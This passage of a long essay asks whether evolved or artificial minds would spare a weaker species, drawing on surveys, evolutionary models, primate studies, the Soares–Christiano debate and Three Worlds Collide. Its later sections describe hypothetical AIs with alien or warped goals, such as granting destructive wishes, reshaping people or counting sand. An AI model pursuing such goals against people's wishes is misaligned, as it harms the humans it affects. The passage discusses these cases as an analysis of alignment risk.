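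In the second of three experiments, people valued ten aliens who could tell apart very similar shades or objects as much as about 16 who could not. They valued ten aliens with human-like DNA as much as about 12 without it. The number of limbs made almost no difference, and neither did whether the aliens hid after stealing food, although people took hiding as a sign of consciousness. A larger experiment with 390 people gave broadly similar results.

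A strange appearance may therefore matter less than one would fear, at least when people only read about it. The results also fit poorly with Singer's view that killing is more serious when the victim is self-aware, because being able to recognise themselves in a mirror helped the aliens less than good eyesight did.

Humans might care more about how aliens behaved than about what their bodies were like. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, asked people to place 30 people, animals, plants and natural places in circles of moral concern, ranging from those they felt obliged to protect to those they felt deserved no concern. None of the 30 was an alien. Family and friends came first, and most humans came before animals, but people gave less concern to villains than to plants. Humans might put even very intelligent aliens in the outermost circle if they discovered that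 the aliens ate their own children.

Crimston and colleagues also tried to measure how much people would give up. They asked 289 people to imagine a dictator who was about to wipe out various groups, including Africans, chimpanzees, ants and redwood trees, unless somebody volunteered to die instead. People with wider moral concern said they were more willing to volunteer, but the difference was small after the researchers controlled for 17 other measures. One standard deviation more concern went with 0.16 standard deviations more willingness.

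Not everyone puts humans first. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) analysed surveys of 7,443 students and about 640,000 members of the public. At least a quarter of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. Differences between countries explained only 5% to 7% of the variation, so a single country could contain both people who would defend the aliens and people who would kill them.

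If people thought of aliens as animals, they might object less to exterminating them painlessly than to keeping them in zoos with small cages. In three studies with 472 people, *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (2025) found that participants thought torturing an animal was worse than killing it. For human victims, this difference was much smaller or reversed.

Taking more time to decide might not help the aliens. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) suggests that people like animals emotionally but, when they deliberate, give humans higher moral status. A government would probably decide the aliens' fate after long deliberation, and its members might never have seen an alien.

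### From answers to actions

People can express more concern for animals in a survey than they show in what they eat. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group concerned with animals, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Only about 5% of Americans call themselves vegetarian, so many of those who supported banning slaughterhouses must eat meat.

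People who say they care about farm animals but buy cheap eggs are not necessarily lying. A shopper who gives up cheap eggs saves almost no hens, while a law can change how every farm works. In 2018 nearly 63% of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, although it was likely to raise prices. People may therefore be kinder as voters than as customers, which would help aliens if voters decided what happened to them.

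The aliens would also need the voters to control everyone who could reach them. Suppose that ten governments or companies had suitable ships, and that each independently had a 5% chance of attacking. The chance that at least one of them would attack is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

even though each of them would probably leave the aliens alone. With a hundred such powers, it rises to over 99%. India can protect North Sentinel Island because it alone controls the surrounding waters. The whaling commission had no navy, and for decades it did not even know how many whales the Soviet fleets were killing.

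## Whether evolution tends to produce concern for outsiders

How humans have treated one another and whales is evidence about aliens only if similar causes shaped humans and aliens. Natural selection is the one cause we can be fairly sure they share. It operates wherever things copy themselves, the copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. It doesn't require DNA or a planet like Earth. We know of no other way for something as complicated as an animal to arise, except through design by a creature that evolved.

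### Relatives and partners

Selection often produces animals that help others at their own expense. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how this happens among relatives, through what biologists now call kin selection. A gene for helping can spread if the relatives who benefit tend to carry copies of it. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

rb > c

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more, *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so the gene spreads. For a first cousin, *rb* is only 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so the gene dies out. An alien shares no ancestors with humans, so *r* is zero, and kin selection would not favour a human who gave up anything for it, however much the alien gained.

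Robert Trivers extended the explanation to unrelated animals in 1971. Two animals that meet repeatedly can both gain by trading favours, although each would do better in any single meeting by accepting a favour and returning nothing. Let *c* be what a favour costs the giver, *b* what it brings the receiver, and *w* the chance after each meeting that the two will meet again. An animal whose partner cooperates until cheated can earn *b* − *c* at each of 1 ÷ (1 − *w*) meetings on average, or cheat and earn *b* once. Cooperating pays better when

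(b − c) ÷ (1 − w) > b

which simplifies to

w > c ÷ b

If a favour takes 1 from the giver and brings the receiver 3, cooperation is worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting again, *w*, is above one in three. But the stronger side's gain depends on how much the weaker side can give back. If humans gave up 1 by sparing the aliens and the aliens could return only 0.5, *w* would have to be greater than 1/0.5, or 2, which is impossible for a probability.

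Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue with the writer Keith Cooper, applies kin selection and reciprocity to interstellar messages. A civilisation that sent one would be helping unrelated strangers and might wait millennia for a reply that never came, so neither mechanism gives it much reason to transmit. This is weaker evidence against mercy, because running a powerful transmitter for centuries takes far more resources than leaving a planet alone.

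People help strangers they will never see again. Delton and colleagues argued in 2011 that selection can favour this because our ancestors could not tell which strangers would come back. If a lasting partnership is worth 20 points and helping someone who then disappears loses 1, helping is worthwhile on average when the chance of a partnership is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. This supports Yudkowsky's view that poor bookkeeping was one of the causes that widened human friendship. However, it favours kindness to strangers who might prove useful, and an obviously helpless species would fall below the threshold.

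Reputation could help a little more. If people choose partners partly by watching how others treat the weak, a merciful person gains allies even though the weak can give nothing back. But this works only if onlookers care about the particular victim, and few people care enough about rats to end a friendship with someone who poisons them.

### Generosity and war

Selection can also favour kindness and cruelty together. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace to Darwin the idea that generosity within groups and hostility between them evolved jointly. This is puzzling because each trait seems to reduce the number of offspring a person has. An altruist gives things away, and someone hostile to outsiders misses the chance to trade and may die fighting them.

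In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated a population in which one gene determined whether people were altruistic and another determined whether they were parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant.

| Type | Gives to its own group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
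| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Each of the 20 groups had 26 members per generation. An altruist gave up 0.01 points to produce 0.02 points for the whole group to share, and so got back less than 0.001. A tolerant person gained 0.001 points from each tolerant member of a neighbouring group, or up to 0.026 in all. Within each group, tolerant non-altruists therefore had the most children.

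War could reverse this. Each generation, every group met another. The meeting was more likely to turn hostile if the two groups had more parochial members, and a hostile meeting was more likely to become a war if one side had many more fighters. For example, if 80% of one group and 50% of the other were parochial altruists, a hostile meeting had a 30% chance of becoming a war. About 14% of the fighters on both sides then died. If the stronger group won, it also killed 75% of the survivors on the losing side, and its own children took their places.

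Over thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists, about 15% were parochial, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% were altruists, about 85% were parochial, three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6% of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate of early humans' death rate from war that is more than three times as high. The population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

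Tolerant altruists would make the best neighbours for aliens, but they were rare in both conditions. In the peaceful condition, people mostly left outsiders alone because they gained from contact with them, but few would make a sacrifice for anybody. In the warlike condition, most people would make sacrifices, but only for their own side. The same rules led to both conditions, so knowing how selection works would not tell us which one an alien species was in.

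The simulation shows what could have happened, and Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found the genes it assumes. They also say that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea that they cite, people gave more to members of their own language group and punished outsiders more heavily for treating a member of that group unfairly. But according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, the evidence that the two traits go together is mixed in both small and industrial societies.

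The result also depends on how a species lives. In the simulation, larger groups and more migration made war deaths and parochial altruists less common, because the groups became more alike. Aliens who mixed freely across their whole planet might never have gone through this kind of selection.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close relatives of humans, and their lineages split only 1.5 to 2 million years ago, according to Live Science's *Bonobos are just as aggressive as chimps, but there's a key difference* (2026). If shared ancestry alone determined how a species treats outsiders, the two should treat them in much the same way.

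*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities.

| | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
|---|---|---|
| Years of observation, all communities together | 426 | 92 |
| Killings that researchers saw | 58 | 0 |
| Killings they inferred from strong evidence | 41 | 0 |
| Killings they suspected | 53 | 1 |

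If bonobos killed as often as chimpanzees do on average, 92 years of observation should have produced about 33 killings. But chimpanzees differ greatly by region. Eastern chimpanzees killed significantly more often than bonobos, while western chimpanzees did not. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killings stayed rare in the Taï forest, in the west, even when the population was denser than it is now.

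Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people had caused the killings among chimpanzees by cutting down forest or attracting the animals with food, as some researchers had claimed. The community with the highest rate, Ngogo in Uganda, lived in a fairly undisturbed forest where nobody had fed the chimpanzees. Killings were more common where there were more males and more chimpanzees per square kilometre. Males made up 92% of the attackers, and 62 of the 99 victims in the more certain cases belonged to another community.

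When chimpanzees killed members of another community, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one, which is the most worrying finding for weak aliens. In Scientific American's *why chimpanzees kill*, Wilson links lethal aggression to unequal power, which lets one group kill members of another at little risk. Humans in the thought experiment are in the same position. Killing can also help the attackers' group reproduce. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that after the Ngogo chimpanzees had killed many of their neighbours and taken over territory, their females had more infants and more of the infants survived.

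Chimpanzees have also killed members of another species much like their own. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in Gabon. In each, a large party of chimpanzees killed an infant gorilla. The attackers may have been hunting, removing competitors for food, or both.

Chimpanzees can kill former companions as well as strangers. The Ngogo chimpanzee community grew to about 200 members and then split in two by the end of 2017. Sunday Times' *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) reports that one side has since killed at least 28 of the other, most of them infants. The adult males on both sides had grown up together and cooperated for years. If chimpanzees can do this, living beside humans for a long time might not keep aliens safe.

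Bonobos may quarrel as much as chimpanzees and still rarely kill. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, watched 22 groups in zoos and found no overall difference in aggression between the species. But they mostly counted threats and chases, and zoo groups have no neighbours to raid. *Origins of violence* (2026) finds that across primates, species with more frequent mild aggression are no more likely to kill.

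Bonobos may kill outsiders too. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026) describes a meeting in August 2024 in which members of one community attacked a mother from another and carried off her infant, which died the next day. Halk TV's *Maymunlar cehennemi* reports that the researchers do not call this a deliberate killing, since rough handling or hunger could have caused the death.

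Food and female alliances probably help explain why bonobos and chimpanzees differ. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where food is more plentiful and evenly spread. Bryon and colleagues describe a theory that this allowed females to stay together, form alliances against aggressive males and choose gentler mates. If the theory is right, a change in the food supply greatly changed how a clever, social animal treats its neighbours in under two million years, whereas aliens would have evolved separately from us for billions of years.

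*A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that biologists do not know whether humans and chimpanzees inherited lethal raiding from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Only separate evolution would give us much reason to expect such raiding in aliens.

### Crows and octopuses

Apes are too closely related to humans to show what intelligence looks like when it evolves separately. Crows are better evidence, because the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and was not especially clever. Octopuses are better still, since their line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago.

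Like humans, many crows and related birds live in families or larger groups, and ravens keep track of who treats them fairly. Massen and colleagues (2015) gave pairs of ravens a task in which both had to pull a string to bring food within reach. When one bird took both rewards, its partner became unwilling to cooperate with it. Horn and colleagues (2016) found that azure-winged magpies, which help to raise one another's chicks, would deliver food to group members without getting any themselves. Selection therefore seems to have produced both fair dealing and generosity more than once, but in these experiments the birds that benefited were familiar companions.

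An octopus has about 500 million neurons and can solve puzzles, but it usually lives alone and dies within a year or two. A mother guards her eggs and generally dies around the time they hatch, so she never raises her young. Many octopuses eat smaller members of their own species. Some still cooperate with animals that are useful to them, hunting alongside reef fish and punching those that get in the way or contribute too little.

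A species may need social life and teaching before it can develop technology. If so, technological aliens would probably be more like crows, which are social, than octopuses, which are mostly solitary, and would have some feelings for their companions. But we could infer little from this about their feelings for outsiders.

### What aliens might have in common

Separate species might share some values because few alternatives work. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that aliens would think enough like humans to converse with them. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to decide how to use its resources. He also thought that minds search through simple ideas before complicated ones, and that useful simple ideas are scarce.

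Minsky based this on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They listed the simplest possible computer programs and examined the first few thousand. Most stopped, erased their data or repeated themselves forever. The only interesting thing any of the rest did was count. A mind that tries out simple procedures would therefore come across ordinary arithmetic long before any alternative. Minsky thought basic ideas about trade might be nearly as universal.

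Returning favours could well be one of these simple ideas. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament of programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma around 1980, the winner was the shortest program, which cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move. But a rule of sparing those who cannot retaliate is no simpler than a rule of taking from them, so the scarcity of simple ideas gives no reason to expect mercy. Minsky was explaining how aliens might think, and he expected conversation only if they were "motivated to cooperate", though he called his own arguments "very weak".

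Some evolutionary biologists look for convergence in how aliens' bodies are organised. Life on Earth became more complex when things that had reproduced separately joined together: genes formed genomes, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies. Each step required some way to remove nearly all conflict between the parts. For example, every cell in a human body descends from one fertilised egg, so a liver cell can pass on its genes by helping the sperm or eggs. Complex aliens would probably have gone through similar steps, and at some level their parts would cooperate almost perfectly. That cooperation would not imply concern for outsiders, since a tiger's cells also cooperate almost perfectly and this helps the tiger kill.

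The historian of science David Dunér argues in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, a chapter of Douglas Vakoch's collection *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014), that intelligence, communication and technology could not emerge without intersubjectivity, roughly the ability to share and understand what others experience. This seems plausible for any species whose members build on one another's discoveries. But understanding what others feel is also useful to liars and torturers. Dunér gives a good reason to expect that aliens could work out that humans wanted to live, but this would help humans only if the aliens also cared.

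### How a species breeds and lives

Whatever aliens have in common, their families might be very different from ours. Darwin imagined intelligent hive-bees who would think it a duty to kill their brothers, which fits Hamilton's rule quite well. If a queen mates with one male, her daughters share three-quarters of their genes with one another but only a quarter with their brothers. A worker would therefore need to give a brother three times as much help as a sister for the same genetic benefit.

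The number of young a species produces also matters. If each mother lays 10,000 eggs and the population stays steady, only two of her young survive on average. Parents who grieved for every death would have little time for anything else. Such a species might value adults who had proved themselves but not care about losing infants, and it might not care about the loss of a small, helpless civilisation either.

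If aliens reproduced by cloning, members of a family would be genetically identical, with a relatedness of one. Selection would favour an individual that died for its relatives if they gained even slightly more offspring than it lost. Individual lives might seem about as important to these aliens as skin cells do to us, and they might kill a few million humans before realising that we value each life more than they do. The insect-like species in *Ender's Game* makes roughly this mistake.

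Mercy seems most likely to come from raising helpless young, because selection then favours tenderness towards creatures that can do nothing in return. Whether that tenderness extends to outsiders depends on how parents recognise their own offspring. A reed warbler feeds whatever begs in its nest, including a young cuckoo several times its size. A ewe learns her lamb's smell within hours of birth and then drives other lambs away. Humans are more like the warbler, since a puppy or even a drawing with large eyes can make them feel protective. An intelligent species descended from something like sheep might love its children as much as humans do but feel nothing for anyone else's.

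Humpback whales may protect other species. Pitman and colleagues (2017) collected reports of humpbacks approaching and harassing killer whales. In most of the attacks where observers could identify the prey, it was another species, such as a seal. The humpbacks may simply respond to the sound of killer whales hunting, which helps them protect their own calves. They could then save a seal without knowing what the killer whales were attacking.

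### Sixty human societies

The best evidence that cooperation leads to shared moral rules comes from humans. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They searched ethnographic records of 60 societies from around the world for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property.

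They found 962 passages that morally judged one of these, and 961 of the judgements were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of the owner. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were found in every region of the world.

This is impressive evidence about humans, but for predicting aliens the 60 societies are closer to one case than to sixty, much as sixty siblings would be a poor sample for studying eye colour in general. All of their members inherited the same kind of brain from ancestors who lived a few hundred thousand years ago at most, and neighbouring societies also learn from each other.

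The study's theory is more useful here than its count, because it supports Ruse's idea that rules such as returning favours would suit almost any social species. But the list has no rule about sparing outsiders too weak to be useful, and several of its virtues could even make an attack easier. The invaders of the Chatham Islands, for example, could have been brave, loyal and obedient, and could have divided the land fairly among themselves.

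### What selection leaves open

An intelligent species would almost certainly try to survive, and would defend itself or its group. If its members lived together, they would probably help relatives and deal fairly with useful partners. These values could make humans and aliens good trading partners, but could also lead either species to destroy the other out of fear or for land.

Whether a species would also be merciful to the powerless is a different matter. Christiano argued that selection would barely act on a very small amount of kindness, and population genetics gives a rough threshold for this. In a population with *N* breeding members, luck matters more than selection for any trait that changes the number of offspring by much less than

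1 ÷ (2N)

Geneticists often put *N* at about 10,000 for much of human prehistory, which puts the threshold at one part in 20,000. If a tendency toward kindness changed a person's number of offspring by one part in a million, its effect would be one-fiftieth of the threshold. The same is true of a taste for cruelty with an equally small effect.

Selection can still influence these small preferences indirectly, through feelings that evolved for other purposes. Christiano's hope that many species would spare a weaker one therefore depends on details such as how a species recognises its young, how often it meets strangers, and whether those strangers have usually been partners or raiders.

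## Whether concern survives power and reflection

Humans who spared the aliens would still have enormous power over them, and might use it in ways the aliens didn't like. Nate Soares expects humans to teach a young alien species friendship instead of simply granting its wishes. Paul Christiano expects ordinary people to let the aliens decide for themselves. They disagree about what a slight concern for the weak would become once people had the power to act on it and plenty of time to reflect.

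### Many ways to grant a wish

Soares argues that "satisfying the preferences of weak agents", which he calls pseudokindness, could mean many different aims, most of which would ruin those agents. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, for example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much wiser they became. Or it might decide that all forms of life count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

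Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Humans could make similar mistakes with aliens. A government that had promised to protect alien culture might forbid the aliens to change it. The government might also give weapons to whichever alien asked first.

A long list of bad readings does not show that a bad one is likely. A stranger asked for help getting to the station could send the person there in an ambulance, but strangers hardly ever read the request that way. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the stranger and the person asking share very many unspoken values. Humans and aliens would share far fewer, so humans would have to ask the aliens what they want.

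Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would act on a kind preference without being influenced by their other preferences. People who want to preserve nature also hate pain. With enough power, they might eliminate parasitic larvae that eat their victims alive, or alter the larvae to anaesthetise the victims first. Similarly, humans who wanted to preserve a solitary alien species but felt sorry for lonely creatures might redesign it to enjoy company.

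A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, which reprints much of the exchange between Soares and Christiano, compares this to patriotism. Someone who loves their country's culture and could rewrite every detail of it would probably make so many improvements that other people who loved it would be appalled. People who love dogs might likewise make them prettier and more obedient. But most people would not rebuild their friends to suit their own taste. The commenter thinks this is because human cultures have spent a long time shaping how people care for one another. How much humans changed the aliens might therefore depend on whether they saw the aliens as friends or as something more like dogs.

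### Asking first, or staying away

Christiano predicted that people would ask the aliens what they wanted and stop if they objected. His prediction was about humans rather than all possible minds, and about aliens who could communicate clearly and whose wishes were about as consistent as human ones. People who try to respect others usually care about their independence. They can avoid doing something the aliens consider as bad as death without working out what the aliens would want after ideal reflection. Christiano accepts that some utilitarians might "help" the aliens in a way the aliens consider that bad, but he thinks such utilitarians are unusual.

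Asking would prevent the mistakes that the aliens could recognise. They would object to the worm paradise on the first day. Soares is more worried about aliens who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Suppose humans offered the aliens 50 improvements, each of which left them with 98% of what they had valued before it. They would finish with

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

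of their original values, though they had never objected. Soares compares this to giving great power to teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to them permanently.

But a species can abandon many of its old values without coming to harm. Modern religious freedom would have horrified most Europeans of 1500, but few of their descendants want to go back. Soares's example is most worrying when the aliens cannot undo a change they regret. Humans could reduce this danger by offering changes slowly and leaving some aliens unchanged, so that the others could see what they were giving up.

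Another participant pointed out to Soares that humans could also leave the aliens alone. Vladimir Nesov treats strict non-intervention as the simplest version of pseudokindness. The strong would set aside some resources and let the weak and their surroundings develop without any contact, since every contact is a chance to influence them. Nesov notes that a species left alone can still destroy itself. It might also want help that strict non-intervention would deny it, such as medicine during a plague.

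Staying away would not make the aliens and humans equals either. One commenter argues that if Superman came to Earth and only rescued people and arrested criminals, he would still be its ruler in effect, because he could demand almost anything and nobody could stop him. Another replies that power alone does not make him a ruler, and that he would be acceptable if he did not intervene. Human restraint might reassure the aliens for as long as they trusted humans not to change their minds.

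### Whether longer thought would remove the concern

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accepts that people now care a little about what existing creatures want, but he expects that they would change their minds. He thinks they may eventually see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones they could create. Someone's concern for living rats, for example, might turn into concern for an ideal rat that was not much like a real one. He thinks it more likely than not that he would end up giving no special consideration to beings that happened to be alive in 2022.

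Habryka compares this to the loss of belief in gods. A person from an ancient society might be shocked that modern people do nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people do nothing because they no longer think the idea of a god describes anything real, not because they have become crueller to gods. Habryka suspects that "agent", "weak", "existing" and "preference" are also confused ideas that wiser minds would replace.

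The comparison with giving up offerings to Zeus is weaker for aliens who can talk. People hurt nobody when they stopped making those offerings, but the aliens would still be there to object. Habryka says he does not really know what it means for a rat to want something, but it would be much harder to doubt that a creature pleading for its life wanted to live.

Christiano replies that Habryka is making a claim about human nature that most people would be sceptical of. He does not believe that humans would lose 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had time to reflect. Even a loss that large might not doom the aliens. People who would have given up a millionth of their resources to spare them would still give up one part in 100 million. On Ord's figures, that is about 600 times what a civilisation would lose by delaying its expansion across the universe by a month.

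Ryan Greenblatt also finds Habryka's prediction implausible. He can imagine deciding that the resources keeping copies of himself alive would do more good elsewhere, but this is partly because he would consent to it. He thinks he and most other people would still want to preserve anyone who did not wish to die. He also expects many people to make promises and trades before they finish reflecting, so concerns they later lose could still affect what happens.

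Another participant argued that people who cared about others would not let their reflection lead to a horrifying result. Habryka answered that the result would not horrify those who reached it. His example was people who have come to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter. They are content with that conclusion, but the reasoning that led them to it horrifies him. This is a good reply, because someone whose values change slowly may never feel they should stop.

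Reflection could change people's idea of kindness in many ways without making it right to kill the aliens. In one participant's example, people may disagree about whether to make fish happy, preserve their natural surroundings or avoid interfering with them, but some options are better by all of these standards than killing the fish. Most disputes about what kindness means would therefore not endanger the aliens, though they might still be killed by people who think it kinder to replace them with happier creatures.

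Habryka expects reflection to be chaotic, so that even humans might end up with different ideas of kindness. This could help the aliens. If one person in a thousand still cared about them and gave up a millionth of their share, humanity would be giving up a billionth of its resources, which is 60 times what a month's delay would take. But those few people could protect the aliens only if everyone else respected their claim to the aliens' star or was willing to trade for it.

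People can also care about how a species lives without caring whether it continues. One participant in the debate would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming, and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without any chickens. Humans with similar feelings about the aliens might make them comfortable and encourage them to stop having children, which would end the species without killing anyone. Unlike chickens, the aliens could say that they wanted descendants.

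### Three Worlds Collide

Most of these arguments assume that the aliens' way of life harms nobody. In *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines what compassionate people would do if it harmed others. A human spaceship meets an alien one beside an exploded star. The aliens' technology is weaker, and they leave their ship undefended as a sign of goodwill. Their greeting, in a rough machine translation, includes "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies".

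In the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew discover that this is meant as a compliment. A parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but one. The children are small but have full-sized brains, and they talk and scream as the adults eat them. The Babyeaters, as the crew call them, love their children and could alter themselves to have only one each. They choose not to because they regard the sacrifice as the centre of morality, and their word for "good" literally means eating children.

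The crew's psychologist explains how the aliens' baby-eating could have evolved. Their ancestors kept all their young in shared pens and could not feed them all. Each parent gained by having more children in the pen, but the tribe did better if adults ate most of them early, so it punished anyone who spared their own. Honour and friendship later grew out of the same feelings. Yudkowsky has admitted that he chose the baby-eating first and invented the explanation afterwards, so the story is not evidence about how aliens are likely to evolve. He says in his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* that he wrote it partly to illustrate points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain morality as part of the natural world.

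The Babyeaters closely fit the thought experiment because they are intelligent, strange, weaker than humans and friendly at first. They have been at peace with one another since adopting science, although in their last war the scientists killed everyone who rejected it. The novelist Peter Watts writes in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew find it surprisingly hard to explain why eating babies is wrong.

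Humans with the best intentions could destroy the Babyeaters by convincing them that they are wrong, which might be even worse than failing to convince them. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy". The psychologist warns that if they came to believe they had done something terrible, nothing could stop them from exterminating themselves.

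The humans then meet the Super Happy People, who are far more advanced and want to end suffering by altering other minds. They offer to remove human pain and stop Babyeater children from suffering, and in return they would change themselves to value things such as art and humour. Readers discuss this offer in the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part. The Babyeaters refuse, but the Super Happy People intend to change them anyway. The humans could escape by blowing up a star to cut the route to Earth, but this would destroy the human colony at that star. Yudkowsky wrote two endings and let the true one depend on whether a reader suggested this escape in time.

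Humans who want to change the Babyeaters by force are now in the Babyeaters' position themselves. Several principles treat the two cases alike.

| Principle | May humans stop the baby-eating? | May the Super Happy People remove human pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Never interfere with another species | No | No |
| Prevent as much suffering as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Change others only if you would accept a similar change | Yes, if humans would want someone to stop their own atrocities | Yes, since they offer to change too |
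| Protect victims who object | Yes | Not for adults who object; disputed for children |

The rule against interference protects humans, but it also leaves most Babyeaters to die as children, about 99 for each one who grows up.

A rule of preventing suffering would save the children but would not protect humans from the Super Happy People. It could even support exterminating the Babyeaters. If there were ten billion adults, each generation would eat about 990 billion children, so killing all the adults would prevent far more deaths than it caused. Someone who followed this rule should still prefer to change the Babyeaters if possible, because that would save the children without killing anybody.

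One participant in Soares's debate with Christiano would decide whether to teach aliens friendship by asking whether he would welcome a strange new value from them. This test gives little protection against minds that are happy to change, though it sounds fair. The Super Happy People would give up some of their own values, so they could sincerely claim to be treating humans as they would treat themselves. One reader still calls their deal absurdly one-sided, because humans would lose part of who they are in return for unwanted alien jokes.

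The principle of protecting victims who object comes closest to distinguishing the two cases. Babyeater children beg for their lives, whereas adult humans who would rather keep their pain are nobody's victims. But human children also feel pain, and they never agreed to it. One reader suggests that the Super Happy People could switch pain off at birth and let people switch it on later. That would respect adults' choices, though parents might still see it as an attack on how they raise their children.

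Another reader asks why humans should care about Babyeater children, since people do not try to make lions vegetarian. One answer is that the lions would starve, while the Babyeaters could have fewer children. Yudkowsky and Soares might add that people leave nature alone partly because they do not yet have the power to change it safely. A complaint on TV Tropes, a website about fiction, is that all three species assume others must adopt their way of life. That is too harsh on anyone who only wants to rescue the children, but it applies to humans who would also remake the rest of Babyeater society.

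### Niceness and boundaries

Carlsmith argues that people can respect others without wanting them to share their goals. He imagines law-abiding, friendly people who spend all their spare money making paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but most would treat it as the paperclip-makers' own business, like stamp collecting. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs.

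Someone who wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible has meddling preferences about everything. A living body is an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so in theory a utilitarian with enough power would take it apart and use the matter for something happier. Carlsmith thinks most human morality differs from this because it also includes rules about consent, property and leaving one another in peace. But he does not want people simply to give everyone what they want, because some want to hurt others.

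Carlsmith distinguishes between defending one's own boundaries, competing for things that nobody owns, and attacking others to get more of what one likes. On this view, humans may race peaceful paperclip-making aliens to an empty star but may not take the star the aliens live around. He would consider it a catastrophic waste if the paperclip-makers honestly acquired nearly all the resources of the future, but he doesn't think this would justify the kind of force people may use against an invader. He argues that the more differences people accept as grounds for force, the more they are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values.

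Boundaries do not protect every private act. Parents may not torture a child in their own living room, and Carlsmith thinks outsiders may sometimes cross a national border to stop atrocities. He accepts that saving the Babyeaters' children could justify force, and he approves of the story's humans trying to save the children while preserving the rest of Babyeater culture.

He admits it is often hard to say where a boundary lies. Philosophers disagree about how anyone comes to own anything, and about whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Humans might recognise the aliens' planet as theirs but dispute their claim to its moons, or to a nearby star that the aliens couldn't reach for a thousand years.

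It is also hard to say who deserves this respect. Carlsmith is unusually open to including intelligent beings that are not conscious. One of his reasons is that aliens might have their own idea of what makes a mind matter and decide that human brains lack it. Humans who would resent that exclusion should be careful about excluding others in the same way.

Carlsmith does not claim that his ethic is neutral or that many other minds would arrive at it. People need particular human values to decide what counts as abuse and what is a harmless hobby. The Babyeaters might sincerely respect boundaries and still think that a child's protest did not matter, or that parents who spared their children were the real criminals.

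He also doesn't think that respecting boundaries is enough for a good future. A society could obey all its laws and slowly lose love, joy and even consciousness, unless people who cared about these things had enough power to preserve them. Humans who promised only to leave the aliens alone could likewise keep their promise while the aliens made themselves miserable or died out.

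## Whether artificial minds would share the values of evolved ones

The Babyeaters eat most of their children, but they also love those children, honour their friends and want to survive, much as humans do. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial mind need not have even this much in common with people. An evolved alien would probably have motives to do with food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators or offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent cheats and worry about its reputation. An AI could lack all of these motives and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

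Bostrom repeated the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a shorter version that HotAir reposted as *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines*, he adds that such an AI would be easier to make than one with human values, because counting digits of pi is easy to program and measuring human flourishing is very hard.

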